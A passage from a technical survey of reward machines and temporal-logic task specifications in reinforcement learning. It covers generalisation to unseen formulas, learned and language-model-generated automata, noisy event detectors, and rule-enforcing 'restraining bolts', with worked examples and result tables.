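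| DeepLTL | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, FlatWorld | random reach-avoid sequences | LTL2Action; GCRL-LTL | 16 complex formulas | 0.86–1.00 | not given |
| GenZ-LTL | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv | single reach-avoid subgoals | LTL2Action; GCRL-LTL; DeepLTL; RAD embeddings | 8 complex formulas | 0.93–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 |
| SemLTL | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv with 8 colours | random formulas of increasing difficulty | LTL2Action; DeepLTL | automata averaging over 1,000 states | 0.79–0.91 | not given |
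| StructLTL | modified ZoneEnv, warehouse | sequences of up to 2 Boolean subgoals | LTL2Action; DeepLTL; GenZ-LTL | unseen three-way combinations | 0.77–0.97 | not given |

The rows use different formulas, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Even on the same formulas, a method's scores can differ between studies. Jackermeier and Abate report success rates of 97 to 100 per cent for DeepLTL on their LetterWorld formulas. On four formulas taken from that paper, *One Subgoal at a Time* reports 81 to 91 per cent for the same method, with almost no violations, so nearly all the failures were runs that never finished. This may be because the later study had each agent choose actions deterministically, which can leave an agent in a grid repeating the same moves. Part of GenZ-LTL's lead in LetterWorld may therefore come from the test procedure.

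LTL2Action's results vary even more. It was nearly perfect on six-stage formulas of the kind it had trained on, but averaged 24 per cent on the four harder LetterWorld formulas in *One Subgoal at a Time*, which nest their operators in less familiar ways. In the 2026 experiments by Jackermeier and colleagues, it averaged 59 per cent on the five ordinary ZoneEnv tasks, even with a curriculum they had added to help it. For this kind of encoder, how closely a test formula resembles the training formulas seems to matter more than how long it is.

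### What training and test have in common

These tests use new formulas built from propositions the agent saw in training. An agent trained on twelve letters gets new instructions about the same twelve letters, in grids that follow the same rules. Random layouts make this a broader test than LTL-Transfer's fixed maps, but it gives little evidence of how an agent would handle a new kind of object or different physics. In preliminary experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues replaced the arbitrary code for each proposition with descriptive features, and their agent could then follow some instructions about unseen objects. All six methods in the table also assume that the labelling function is always correct.

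A comparison with a flat reward is hard to set up here, because an agent that sees only rewards cannot know which new task it has been given. The "no formula" baseline in the LTL2Action experiments had a memory and received the same rewards, but it could at best learn one policy that suited many tasks. Beating this baseline shows that the formula carries useful information, which is a much weaker claim than faster learning.

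Researchers could measure how much training the general policy saves by training a flat-reward agent with memory and an agent with a reward machine on one target formula each, then counting the steps each needs to match the general policy. In their main results, these studies instead report success without further training, which corresponds to jumpstart, and omit time to threshold and transfer ratio. The general policy also needs a lot of training, 15 million steps per environment in Jackermeier and Abate's study. If an agent could learn a typical formula from scratch in one million steps, the general policy would reduce total training only from the sixteenth formula onwards.

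## Studies in which the automaton is learned or generated

In most of the experiments so far, a person wrote the automaton or the formula behind it. This takes expertise, and sometimes nobody knows a task's stages in advance. An agent can instead infer the automaton from experience, or a language model can write it from a description. Studies of such automata make one or more of three claims: the automaton fits the task it came from, it speeds up learning on that task, and it or its parts help on another task. Only the last claim is about transfer, and few of the studies tested it.

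### The smallest machine that fits

A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with its rewards or outcome. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the coffee task has recorded three traces (leaving out steps without events):

| Trace | Events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Success | coffee, office | the episode ends with a reward of 1 |
| Missing coffee | office | no reward, and the episode continues |
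| Broken decoration | decoration | the episode ends with no reward |

A program then searches for the machine with the fewest states that gives the right outcome for every trace. The result has four states, like the true machine. These are a success state, a failure state and two ordinary states, u₀ and u₁, with coffee moving the machine from u₀ to u₁. If there were only one ordinary state, the machine would stay in it after coffee, and "office" would have to complete the task from that state in the success trace but not in the missing-coffee trace.

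A machine with a new state for every step of every trace would also fit the data, but it would predict nothing about other traces. A small machine has to treat many histories alike, which lets it generalise.

Even so, the three traces do not determine which transition the machine makes if the agent breaks a decoration while carrying coffee, collects coffee twice, or visits the office twice without coffee. As a result, 32 four-state machines fit the traces, and only one is correct. A trace in which the agent picks up coffee and then breaks a decoration would rule out three quarters of the 32.

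The number of states needed also depends on what the program can observe. If it observes rewards but not whether an episode ended in failure, two states are enough, because breaking a decoration gives zero reward with or without a failure state.

Finding the smallest machine is hard in general because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, as Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) note in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. One option is to translate the question into a logic formula and give it to a solver, first for k = 1, then k = 2 and so on. State merging is faster and runs in polynomial time, but it can miss the smallest machine. It starts with a tree that has one state for each distinct prefix of the traces (five for the traces above) and merges states as long as the result still fits.

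### Revising the machine during training

Xu and colleagues alternate between learning a policy and revising the machine. Their method, joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), runs QRM on its current guess. If an episode's rewards differ from those the guess predicts, the episode is a counterexample, and JIRP infers a new machine that fits all the counterexamples so far. On the coffee task, the guesses might go as follows:

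1. The first guess has one state and always gives zero reward. The agent happens to deliver coffee and receives 1.
2. The smallest machine that fits this episode still has only one state, but gives 1 for every visit to the office. The agent enters the office without coffee and receives 0.
3. No one-state machine fits both episodes, so the next guess has two states.

When JIRP revises its guess of the automaton, it copies an old state's Q-function to any new state with an equal remainder, for the reason proved earlier. A change to the first stage leaves the remainders of later stages intact, so their Q-functions can be reused. A change to the last stage alters the remainder of every earlier stage, so the agent has to relearn all of them.

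Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy if it always infers a smallest machine and its episodes are long enough. For n environment states and m machine states, the proof requires episodes of at least 2ⁿ⁺¹(m + 1) − 1 steps. That is about 8 × 10³⁰ for a map with 100 cells and a two-state machine. The experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps, and they used state merging, for which the guarantee fails. JIRP nevertheless learned optimal policies in all three environments, with results averaged over ten runs:

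| Environment | Steps until JIRP was optimal | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, one task | 100,000 | almost no reward after 2 million steps |
| Office, four tasks | 150,000 | 60 per cent of the optimum after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like world, four tasks | 400,000 | 50 per cent of the optimum after 600,000 steps |

The baselines were a hierarchical agent and a Q-learning agent with a record of which events had already occurred. In the driving task, the car has to stop for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads and not at all on priority roads. The record shows whether the car has stopped before, but not whether it has stopped at the current intersection. Part of JIRP's advantage therefore comes from its better memory. None of the baselines started with the true reward machine, so the results also don't show how much time JIRP lost by having to infer it.

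*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) did make that comparison. Its method, ISA, sorts traces into successes, dead ends and incomplete attempts, as in the coffee example. ISA describes each automaton as a set of logical rules and uses an existing program, ILASP, to find the smallest set that classifies every trace correctly. Transitions carry conditions such as "coffee and not office" instead of complete labels. ISA starts learning automata only after the agent has reached the goal once, and learns a new one after each misclassified trace.

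The agents trained on 100 random office maps with 20,000 episodes on each, and the experiment had ten runs. ISA learned about as fast as QRM with the correct automaton, because most revisions came in the first few episodes. It also needed few examples:

| Task | Successes | Dead ends | Incomplete | Total | Time to learn all automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 0.5 s |
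| Deliver coffee and mail | 5.5 | 9.9 | 19.1 | 34.5 | 43 s |
| Visit four places in order | 1.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 32.5 | 63 s |

The number of successes is close to the number of different paths through the automaton. The coffee task has two paths because the coffee and the office share a cell on some maps, so the agent can finish in one event.

Unlike JIRP, ISA resets all its Q-functions whenever the automaton changes, so a late revision makes the agent forget what it has learned. Reward shaping helped the agent recover and greatly sped up learning, using a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the accepting state.

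Irrelevant propositions slow the search for an automaton. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues removed those that the coffee-and-mail task does not use, ISA needed 46 per cent fewer examples and took 92 per cent less time. Transfer therefore makes each automaton harder to learn, because it requires a large set of propositions shared by many tasks. Their journal article, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), speeds up the search by excluding automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. It also reports that, in a continuous environment, agents with learned automata eventually performed as well as those with hand-written ones.

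### Machines that provide memory

The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless to an agent that sees only part of its environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a building with a hallway and three rooms. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent can see only the room it is in. A one-state machine that gives 1 for each cookie reproduces the rewards perfectly, but does not help the agent remember which room it has already checked. A four-state machine can help it remember, with states for "no cookie", "cookie in an unknown room", "cookie in green" and "cookie in blue".

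Toro Icarte and colleagues look for the machine that best predicts what the agent will see next. For each machine state and current label, their program counts the different labels that have come next, and adds the logarithm of that count to the machine's penalty at every step. From the hallway, the agent can enter the orange room, the green room with or without a cookie, or the blue room with or without a cookie. The one-state machine therefore has five possibilities, for a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61. When the four-state machine is in the state "cookie in green", the green room must have the cookie and the blue room must be empty, so there are only three possibilities and the penalty drops to log 3 ≈ 1.10.

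The program finds a good machine by local search, changing one transition at a time and restarting from a random machine when it gets stuck. With up to a million steps of experience, this search found better machines than two commercial solvers, which did best on small data sets. During training, the agent searches for a new machine whenever it sees a label that the current machine rules out. If it finds a better one, it relearns its policy from scratch.

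Replaying experience in other machine states needs more care when the environment is only partly visible. An agent that enters the green room and sees a cookie cannot use this step to learn about the state "cookie in blue", because the step could never happen in that state. Toro Icarte and colleagues replay a step only in states where it is possible according to the machine, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

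They tested the method in the cookie building and two similar environments, where the agent had to follow a symbol to the right room or find two keys. It outperformed four standard deep learning algorithms, three of which used recurrent networks as memory. Adding QRM sped up learning further but made it less stable.

### Learning from an expert without labels

All these methods assume that someone has supplied the event detectors. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the event labels together with the machine, using only the states an expert visits and its action probabilities, without any reward data.

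It relies on one observation. If the expert reaches the same cell by two different histories and then behaves differently, the histories must have led to different machine states. A robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order, for example, may pass through the same cell on its way to B and on its way to C. Each such pair of histories rules out some combinations of machine and labels, and a logic solver finds the combinations that remain. (The same reasoning could recover norms from an agent that already follows them.)

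It is sufficient to consider histories up to a length equal to the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of machine states. For the patrol task, on a 4-by-4 grid with a four-state machine, that is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, histories of up to nine steps left only 36 solutions, all of them the true machine and labels under different names. But there were already 414 million informative pairs at this length, which took up about 25 gigabytes.

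The active version queries only the most useful pairs. It samples the remaining candidates and looks for a pair of longer histories for which half the sample predicts the same machine state and half predicts different ones, so that the expert's behaviour can eliminate about half the candidates at once. In the patrol task, the method started with 1,152 candidates and queried 250 pairs at each new history length. With samples of 200 candidates, it narrowed these to the 36 correct ones by length 13 in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average.

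On a map with only 16 cells, the active version took about an hour, half as long as the exhaustive one. It also requires the expert's exact action probabilities and a model of how the environment responds to actions. Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation for practical methods. They tested whether the machine fits the expert's behaviour but did not use it to train another agent.

### Machines written by a language model

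Traces are unnecessary if a model can work out the task's stages from a description. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, here mostly GPT-4o) a written task description and an image of the environment. The model writes an automaton, Python code to detect events, and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can take over this role.

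The agent then trains on the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's reward. Its network also receives the current state's instruction as an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" are therefore similar inputs, even if they come from different machines. An agent that has learned to follow one instruction learns to follow the other faster.

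| Environment | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | find keys and open doors in a gridworld | plain DQN; DQN with a curiosity bonus; a language model choosing the actions | only ARM-FM solved the three hardest tasks |
| Craftium | mine a diamond in a 3D Minecraft-like world | the same learner without the machine | ARM-FM consistently finished the whole sequence, while the baseline made little progress |
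| Meta-World | move objects with a simulated robot arm | reward for the finished task only | ARM-FM had a higher success rate on most tasks |

Each result is an average over three runs. The results are good evidence that the generated machines speed up learning, since the environments otherwise reward the agent only at the end. But no agent in these comparisons had a hand-written reward machine or hand-designed intermediate rewards, so the advantage may come from intermediate rewards alone, which a programmer could supply without an automaton.

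Some of the machines needed human help, though the one for the diamond task did not. In one MiniGrid task, the model left out the transition for the agent dropping a key after picking it up, and a person told it to add one. In the hardest corridor task, a person suggested extra rewards for opening doors or entering rooms. For the robot arm, a person rescaled the rewards because the agent had learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination.

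Smaller open models also generated reward machines for 1,000 gridworld tasks, and another language model judged their correctness. The larger of these models were much more reliable, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. *RM-VLM* (2026) generates reward machines from written descriptions, whose events the agent recognises visually.

### Which studies tested another task

The strongest evidence that learned parts help on another task comes from *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023), in which one machine can call another as a program calls a subroutine. Making a book in the paper's Minecraft-like world requires paper and leather, so the book machine calls the paper and leather machines. The map machine also calls the paper machine. An equivalent flat machine can need exponentially more states, because it needs a new copy of a submachine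 wherever a task uses it.

The agent learns the tasks in order of difficulty, using ILASP to learn the reward machines and a deep Q-network for each subtask. It starts a new level only when it performs well enough on all the tasks in the levels below. A person has to assign each task's level in advance.

To learn a machine for a harder task, the agent first has to complete the task a few times by chance. It does so by running randomly chosen subpolicies from easier tasks, and reuse had its clearest effect at this stage. On the "milk bucket" task, in a four-room map with lava, an agent that chose individual actions at random needed 128 times as many episodes to collect the required successes. Such an agent needed 53 times as many on a small open map with lava, and 10 times as many in a water world where touching certain balls ended the episode. Reuse helped less where nothing could end the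 episode early, because an agent had 1,000 steps to find each object by chance. These comparisons do not count the training on easier tasks.

Reusing machines also made the harder ones learnable. The simple milk bucket machine took 1.5 seconds to learn as a hierarchy and 3.2 seconds as a flat machine. JIRP took 17 seconds, and the prediction-based method of Toro Icarte and colleagues took almost six minutes. For making a book, a book with a quill, or a cake, the methods that learn flat machines did not find an informative one within two hours, but the hierarchical method took a few minutes at most.

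However, the search for a new machine slows down as the library grows, because the program has to try every stored machine as a possible part of the new one. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let each new machine call only the submachines it needed, learning in the Minecraft-like world was five to seven times faster.

In ARM-FM, an agent trained on two gridworld tasks also completed an unseen third task with no further training. It received a generated machine for the new task, which combined subgoals similar to those it had learned. This shows that language embeddings can support zero-shot transfer, but one demonstration is little evidence of how often they do.

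The other methods provide weaker evidence of transfer, or none. ISA learned faster when trained on three office tasks together, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues evaluated it on the same three, so this is a benefit of joint training. Their journal article describes generalisation between tasks with common subtasks as a potential benefit of learned automata. JIRP transfers Q-functions only between successive guesses at one task's reward machine, and Xu and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested learning only within each environment.

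### When several machines fit the same traces

Even with more data, it is not always possible to tell which machine is correct. Suppose the agent enters the coffee room through a one-way door and all the decorations are outside. It can then never break a decoration after getting coffee, so a machine that ignores broken decorations at that stage and one that treats them as failures both fit every possible trace. Both also lead to the same optimal policy in this building. Xu and colleagues guarantee only that the learned machine is correct on sequences that can occur in the training environment. In their driving task, JIRP inferred a machine that differed from the true one but agreed with it on all such sequences.

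The difference matters if the agent uses the machine in a building with decorations in the corridor between the coffee and the office. Under zero-shot transfer, an agent with the wrong machine has no reason to walk around them. An agent that keeps learning would find a counterexample the first time it broke a decoration, and could then correct the machine. But it would have to relearn part of the task, and its wrong initial values might make it slower than an agent learning from scratch.

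The same ambiguity can also prevent safe reuse of knowledge. JIRP copies a Q-function only if two machine states give the same rewards for every label sequence, including impossible ones. In the building with the one-way door, the versions of u₁ with and without the decoration rule have identical values, but JIRP would treat them as different and discard what the agent had learned.

Incomplete exploration has a similar effect even when every sequence is possible. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which learns from traces with unreliable labels, warns that an agent may record successes along only one path. Without incomplete and dead-end traces, the program can miss intermediate states and alternative routes. The method therefore adds traces generated from an existing machine, if there is one.

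Transfer also depends on how a method chooses among the machines that fit. For the milk bucket task, the smallest machine has 4 states and 3 transitions, while DeepSynth produced machines with 13 states and 93 transitions on average. Like Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, DeepSynth looks for machines that predict the next label well. Many of its transitions reflected the order in which the agent happened to encounter objects. These transitions make it harder to recognise a stage that the task shares with another task. Methods that prefer the smallest machine can instead merge stages that look the same in training but differ in the target task.

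Another difficulty arises when the program also learns the labels, because their names can differ between machines. The 36 solutions to the patrol task are interchangeable as long as the agent only patrols. But if it learned a delivery task separately, the same room might be "label 2" in one machine and "label 3" in the other, and a program would have to match the names before it could find a stage that the two tasks share. The learned labels also only list which cells belong together on one map, so they would not identify the corresponding rooms in another building.

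## Tests with faulty or missing event labels

An automaton is useful in a new environment only if the agent can recognise the automaton's events there. Suppose a task has five events in sequence, and the detector independently catches each one 95 per cent of the time. The automaton then tracks the task without error in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent of episodes. With ten events, the figure drops to 60 per cent.

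False detections can add up faster, because the detector can make one at any step. If it wrongly reports coffee on 1 per cent of steps, an agent that needs 50 steps to find the coffee has a 39 per cent chance of a false report before it gets there. A false report moves the machine to u₁ (coffee in hand) while the agent has no coffee. Even a perfectly transferred subpolicy would then take the agent to the office, and the machine would give it a reward of 1 for arriving without coffee. A missed detection does less harm, because the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can step off the cell and try again. But trying again helps only if the errors are independent, and a detector that does not recognise the new building's coffee machine will miss it every time.

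### Treating the machine's state as hidden

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that know the reward machine but have only an unreliable detector, so they have to estimate the machine's state. During training, the agents also receive the true rewards. The researchers prove that the quality of the detector does not affect which policy is best, though it can make that policy much easier or harder to learn. They compared three ways of estimating the state:

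- *Thresholding* accepts an event if the detector considers it at least 50 per cent likely, and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Belief updating* keeps a probability for every machine state. After each step, the new probability of state u is the sum of P(u′) · P(σ) over all states u′ and labels σ for which σ takes the machine from u′ to u.
- *History prediction* estimates the machine state directly from everything the agent has observed, usually with a recurrent network.

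In the simplest test, a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. One nearby pyrite cell looks 60 per cent likely to contain gold. With thresholding, the robot digs there, treats the gold as certain and goes to the depot. With belief updating, the robot treats every dig as a fresh chance of finding gold, even though a cell either contains gold or does not. In a cell with a 30 per cent chance of gold, its belief that it has some rises to 51 per cent after two digs and 83 per cent after five, so it keeps digging in the same place. With the history-based version, the robot ignores repeat digs, so it tries several cells.

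The other three domains used neural networks, with these results:

| Domain | Thresholding | Belief updating | History prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light: fetch a package without running a red light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen: finish three chores, then leave | does the chores | stays outside | does the chores |
| Colour matching: touch the pillar of the named colour, then enter a portal | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

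A car that reverses through the junction cannot see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding always treats the car as having done nothing wrong, and the penalty arrives only when the car gets home. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, which the agent cannot check from outside. Belief updating treats each step outside as another independent chance, so its probability that a given chore is done reaches 98 per cent after ten steps, and the agent has no reason to go in. Thresholding happens to work here because each chore is more likely to be unfinished than finished, so it treats them all as unfinished and the agent enters.

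Averaged over eight runs, history prediction learned about as quickly as an agent with perfect labels and performed about as well in the end. An agent with memory but no machine made little progress in any domain. However, the researchers trained the estimators on 2,000 labelled episodes in each neural-network domain, and the agent without a machine had no such data, so the machine may not account for the whole difference.

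Belief updating can also fail to correct an earlier belief, even with an ideal detector. An agent that sees only part of its environment may later learn that a supposed event never happened. But the update can only move probability along the machine's transitions, so if no transition leads back from u₁ to u₀, the probability already assigned to u₁ stays there.

The history network is the most accurate method but the least transferable, because it predicts the states of one particular machine. A new task therefore requires a new network and new labelled histories. Detectors for individual events can be reused with any machine that has the same propositions. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a detector in the traffic-light domain, without training it for the task. With thresholding or belief updating, it tracked the machine's state nearly as accurately as a detector trained on true labels.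 This test used recorded trajectories, and no agent learned from GPT-4o's labels.

### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent has to learn the machine as well. Each proposition has a sensor with known error rates, and Bayes' rule turns the sensor's reading into a probability. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of the map's 108 cells have coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is

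(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Even with this sensor, about one in three coffee detections is false, because coffee is rare. The method, Prob-IRM, assumes that the sensors err independently and that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure, for example because a person tells it.

Prob-IRM samples ten ordinary traces from each uncertain one, using each event's estimated probability as the chance of including it. It then uses ILASP, which ISA also uses, to find a machine that balances simplicity against the number of traces it gets wrong. Traces sampled more often count for more. Prob-IRM can therefore leave a likely sensor error unexplained, whereas ISA has to fit every trace, including those with errors. If episode outcomes disagree too much with the agent's beliefs, Prob-IRM learns a new machine and restarts the policy from scratch.

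The agent tracks its state by belief updating, which has the same flaw here as in the gold mine. In the coffee example, the agent's belief that it has coffee is 0.65 after the sensor first fires. If it then walks into a wall twice, staying on the same cell, and the sensor fires each time, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. The paper reports that the flaw had little practical effect in its experiments.

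Those experiments covered three office tasks and three water world tasks. Most added noise only to the sensor for the first event the agent needs. At the highest noise level, one detection in five is false. Because only two of the 108 cells have coffee, a coffee sensor at this level is still right on about 99.5 per cent of steps.

Prob-IRM solved all six tasks with perfect sensors and when one detection in ten was false. At the highest noise level, its performance dropped only on the task of visiting four places in order, because of one difficult set of maps. It usually performed nearly as well as an agent given a correct hand-written reward machine, though it took longer to learn in the office. ISA did well on five of the six tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noise. A recurrent network failed on four tasks even with perfect sensors. The paper shows these gains in learning curves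 but gives no overall figure. An earlier version of Prob-IRM, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), used Q-tables and worked only in discrete environments.

Errors compound on longer tasks. At the highest noise level, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did somewhat worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each real event has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in a sampled trace, all the events in a three-place task appear in 51 per cent of traces, but all those in a five-place task appear in only 33 per cent, which leaves ILASP few correct examples of success to learn from. Noise also slows ILASP's search. On the four-place task, the search took 27 per cent of the total running time on average at the highest noise level, compared with under 2 per cent at the next level down.

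The results of thresholding again depended on the threshold chosen. When each detection had an 80 per cent chance of being real, a threshold of 0.7 worked well on the coffee task, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, the learned reward machine outperformed the correct one. With the correct machine, small chances of falsely detecting coffee and the office add up over an episode until the agent wrongly concludes that it has delivered the coffee. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine. The result complicates transfer, because a machine that compensates for one set of sensors may describe the task less well for a robot with different ones.

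### Replacing labels with formulas

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use no labels. Their machines have conditions on the raw observation, such as "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" instead of the label "office", where x and y are the agent's coordinates. The environment then only has to output a state and a reward, as most standard environments do.

When given a symbolic machine in advance, their algorithm learns in the same way as QRM. On two office tasks, in both discrete and continuous versions, the two methods produced exactly the same results when run with the same random seeds. This is expected because a label defined by the same formula gives the machine the same information. Both methods outperformed agents without a machine, including a DQN that received the last 100 states.

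A second algorithm, LSRM (unrelated to the lifelong-learning method of the same name), also learns the machine. Like JIRP, it revises the machine after each counterexample, and it does so with a logic solver. In the more general version of LSRM, the user supplies only a template, such as an interval for each coordinate, and the solver fills in the numbers. LSRM learned optimal policies in the discrete office, and good but not optimal ones in the continuous office and in a task where a car climbs one hill, slows almost to a stop in the valley and climbs another. In the continuous office, the learned boundaries of one target region were within about 0.002 cells of the true ones.

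These tests used exact coordinates. Formulas remove the need for a separate detector, but a noisy position sensor could still cause the machine to make false transitions near the edge of a region.

Symbolic machines can also make transfer harder. If the coffee is in a different place in the new building, a labelled machine for "coffee, then office" is still correct, but a symbolic one rewards the agent for going to the old coordinates. If the new robot has a camera instead of coordinates, the labelled machine needs only a new detector, but the symbolic machine's formulas no longer apply. One remedy might be to keep the machine's states and refit the numbers in its formulas, much as Xu and Topcu refitted the regions and times in theirs, though Krug and Neider did not test this.

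### Reusing detectors on new tasks

The experiments above show that agents can learn a task despite faulty labels, or without labels, but they do not measure transfer, because none of them changed the task or the environment after training. The tests on unseen formulas do change the task, but they assume perfect labels, a limitation that Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* proposes following new instructions under noisy labels as future work.

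*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing transfer. Its agent learns event detectors once, from a fixed set of labelled trajectories, then uses them to compute its own rewards for any new reward machine with the same propositions. From the same data, it learns two value functions per proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. It combines these into a potential for reward shaping, using the same rules for "and" and "or" as Boolean task algebra. The environment stays the same across tasks, and the agent trains a new policy from scratch for each one.

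The imported value functions helped most on a simulated robot with drawers and boxes. A person had steered the robot to collect the data, handling at most one box per trajectory. On the task of lifting the red box and holding it as long as possible, the agent with these value functions had an average return of 1,538, compared with 736 for the best trajectory in the data. An agent with the same detectors and reward machine, but with shaping based on the machine alone, scored zero. This is close to the strict comparison described at the start, because the two agents differ only in whether they use value functions learned from earlier data. In a gridworld, both agents scored 1.00 on a three-stage sequence, and they scored 1.00 and 0.97 on a task with a prohibition. The gain was large only where random exploration almost never triggers the relevant events.

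An agent that computes its own rewards can also learn the wrong behaviour. In the robot environment, one baseline used a network trained to predict the rewards for whole tasks. The agent earned high returns according to that network but almost none according to the true labels.

*RM-VLM* also reuses one dataset across tasks, with a vision-language model labelling the images. Its belief update accounts for known preconditions and for how often the model misses or falsely reports each event. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. Estimating the error rates requires some correctly labelled trajectories. The rates may differ in a new building, so someone would have to measure them again there.

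## Restraining bolts: formal results and demonstrations of norms written as automata

In the studies described so far, the event detectors belong to the agent or its trainers. They can also belong to an outside authority that wants the agent to follow certain rules. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) names its version of this setup after the device that droid owners in Star Wars use to control their robots. A restraining bolt has its own sensors, a set of rules and a reward for each rule. It attaches to a learning agent that already has a task, and neither needs access to the other's representation of the world.

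### Two descriptions of one world

One restraining-bolt example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot tracks its own position and where the items and people are, and it gets a reward for each delivery. Without a bolt, it learns to bring one item to anyone by the shortest route. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. To check this, the bolt needs data on who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, none of which the robot can sense or remember.

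Formally, the bolt is a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a formula about the bolt's own propositions and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The formulas are in LTLf or its extension LDLf, which adds regular expressions. In LDLf, ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ holds after some stretch of steps matching the expression ρ, and [ρ]φ means that it holds after every such stretch. The construction works as follows:

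1. A program compiles each formula into a deterministic automaton.
2. At every step, the bolt reads its sensors and updates the automata.
3. It sends the agent the automata's current states, but not the sensor readings. The agent adds these states to its own.
4. It pays rᵢ, in addition to the task reward, whenever the automaton for φᵢ is in an accepting state.

This is the product process described earlier, except that the agent never sees the labels. With two guests, the party automaton needs 16 states for the possible combinations of items served, plus a failure state. Suppose an adult sits at the left table and a child at the right:

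| What the robot does | What the bolt detects | What the robot receives from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| takes beer to the left table | adult has an alcoholic drink | new automaton state |
| takes a snack to the left table | adult has a snack | new automaton state |
| takes juice to the right table | child has a soft drink | new automaton state |
| takes a snack to the right table | child has a snack | accepting state and reward |

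Taking beer to the right-hand table would lead to the failure state and end the episode. The robot can learn to avoid this without any concept of age, because delivering beer to that table is always wrong. In a simulation with two guests, it learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute.

### Why ordinary learning suffices

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy for the task and the rules together by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own state s and the automaton states q. They start with a larger process that also includes the bolt's readings ℓ, which are hidden from the agent. This process is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy. They then show that the value of (q, s, ℓ) is the same for every ℓ, so the agent doesn't need to see the readings to act optimally.

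The rewards depend only on q, s and the action. The next automaton states depend on q and the next readings ℓ′, so De Giacomo and colleagues drop ℓ from the transition probabilities:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

Summing over ℓ′ then gives a Bellman equation for q and s alone.

However, this step assumes that the hidden readings would not help the agent predict what happens next, and the theorem holds only if that is true. The assumption is needed because the next readings can depend on the current ones. In the simulation, the guests stayed in their seats, so a table's position was enough to predict who would receive a drink. If the adult and the child sometimes swapped seats, the same delivery would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and the robot could not tell which. When the hidden readings would help with prediction, the agent faces a partly hidden environment,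 and ordinary Q-learning may not find the best policy.

### One bolt on different agents

The rules refer only to the bolt's propositions, so the same bolt works for agents with different sensors and actions. De Giacomo and colleagues showed this in Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move the paddle, while another could also fire at the bricks. Neither could see the bricks, but both learned to follow the rule. The first trained for one hour and the second for five minutes, on walls of slightly different sizes. Because the ball bounces off bricks that the agent cannot see, Breakout does not strictly meet the theorem's assumption, so learning can evidently succeed without it.

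The experiments also included two robots in Sapientino, a children's game about visiting coloured cells in order. One robot moved in four directions and the other had to turn and drive. Each learned to follow a bolt's rules about the order of the colours.

In these tests, only the rule carried over from agent to agent, and each agent learned its policy from scratch. No experiment compared the agents' learning speed with that of an agent given a flat reward. The researchers also chose each time limit to be long enough for a compliant policy to emerge, so the tests provide little evidence of how reliably or quickly agents learn to comply.

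### Learning a bolt from another agent

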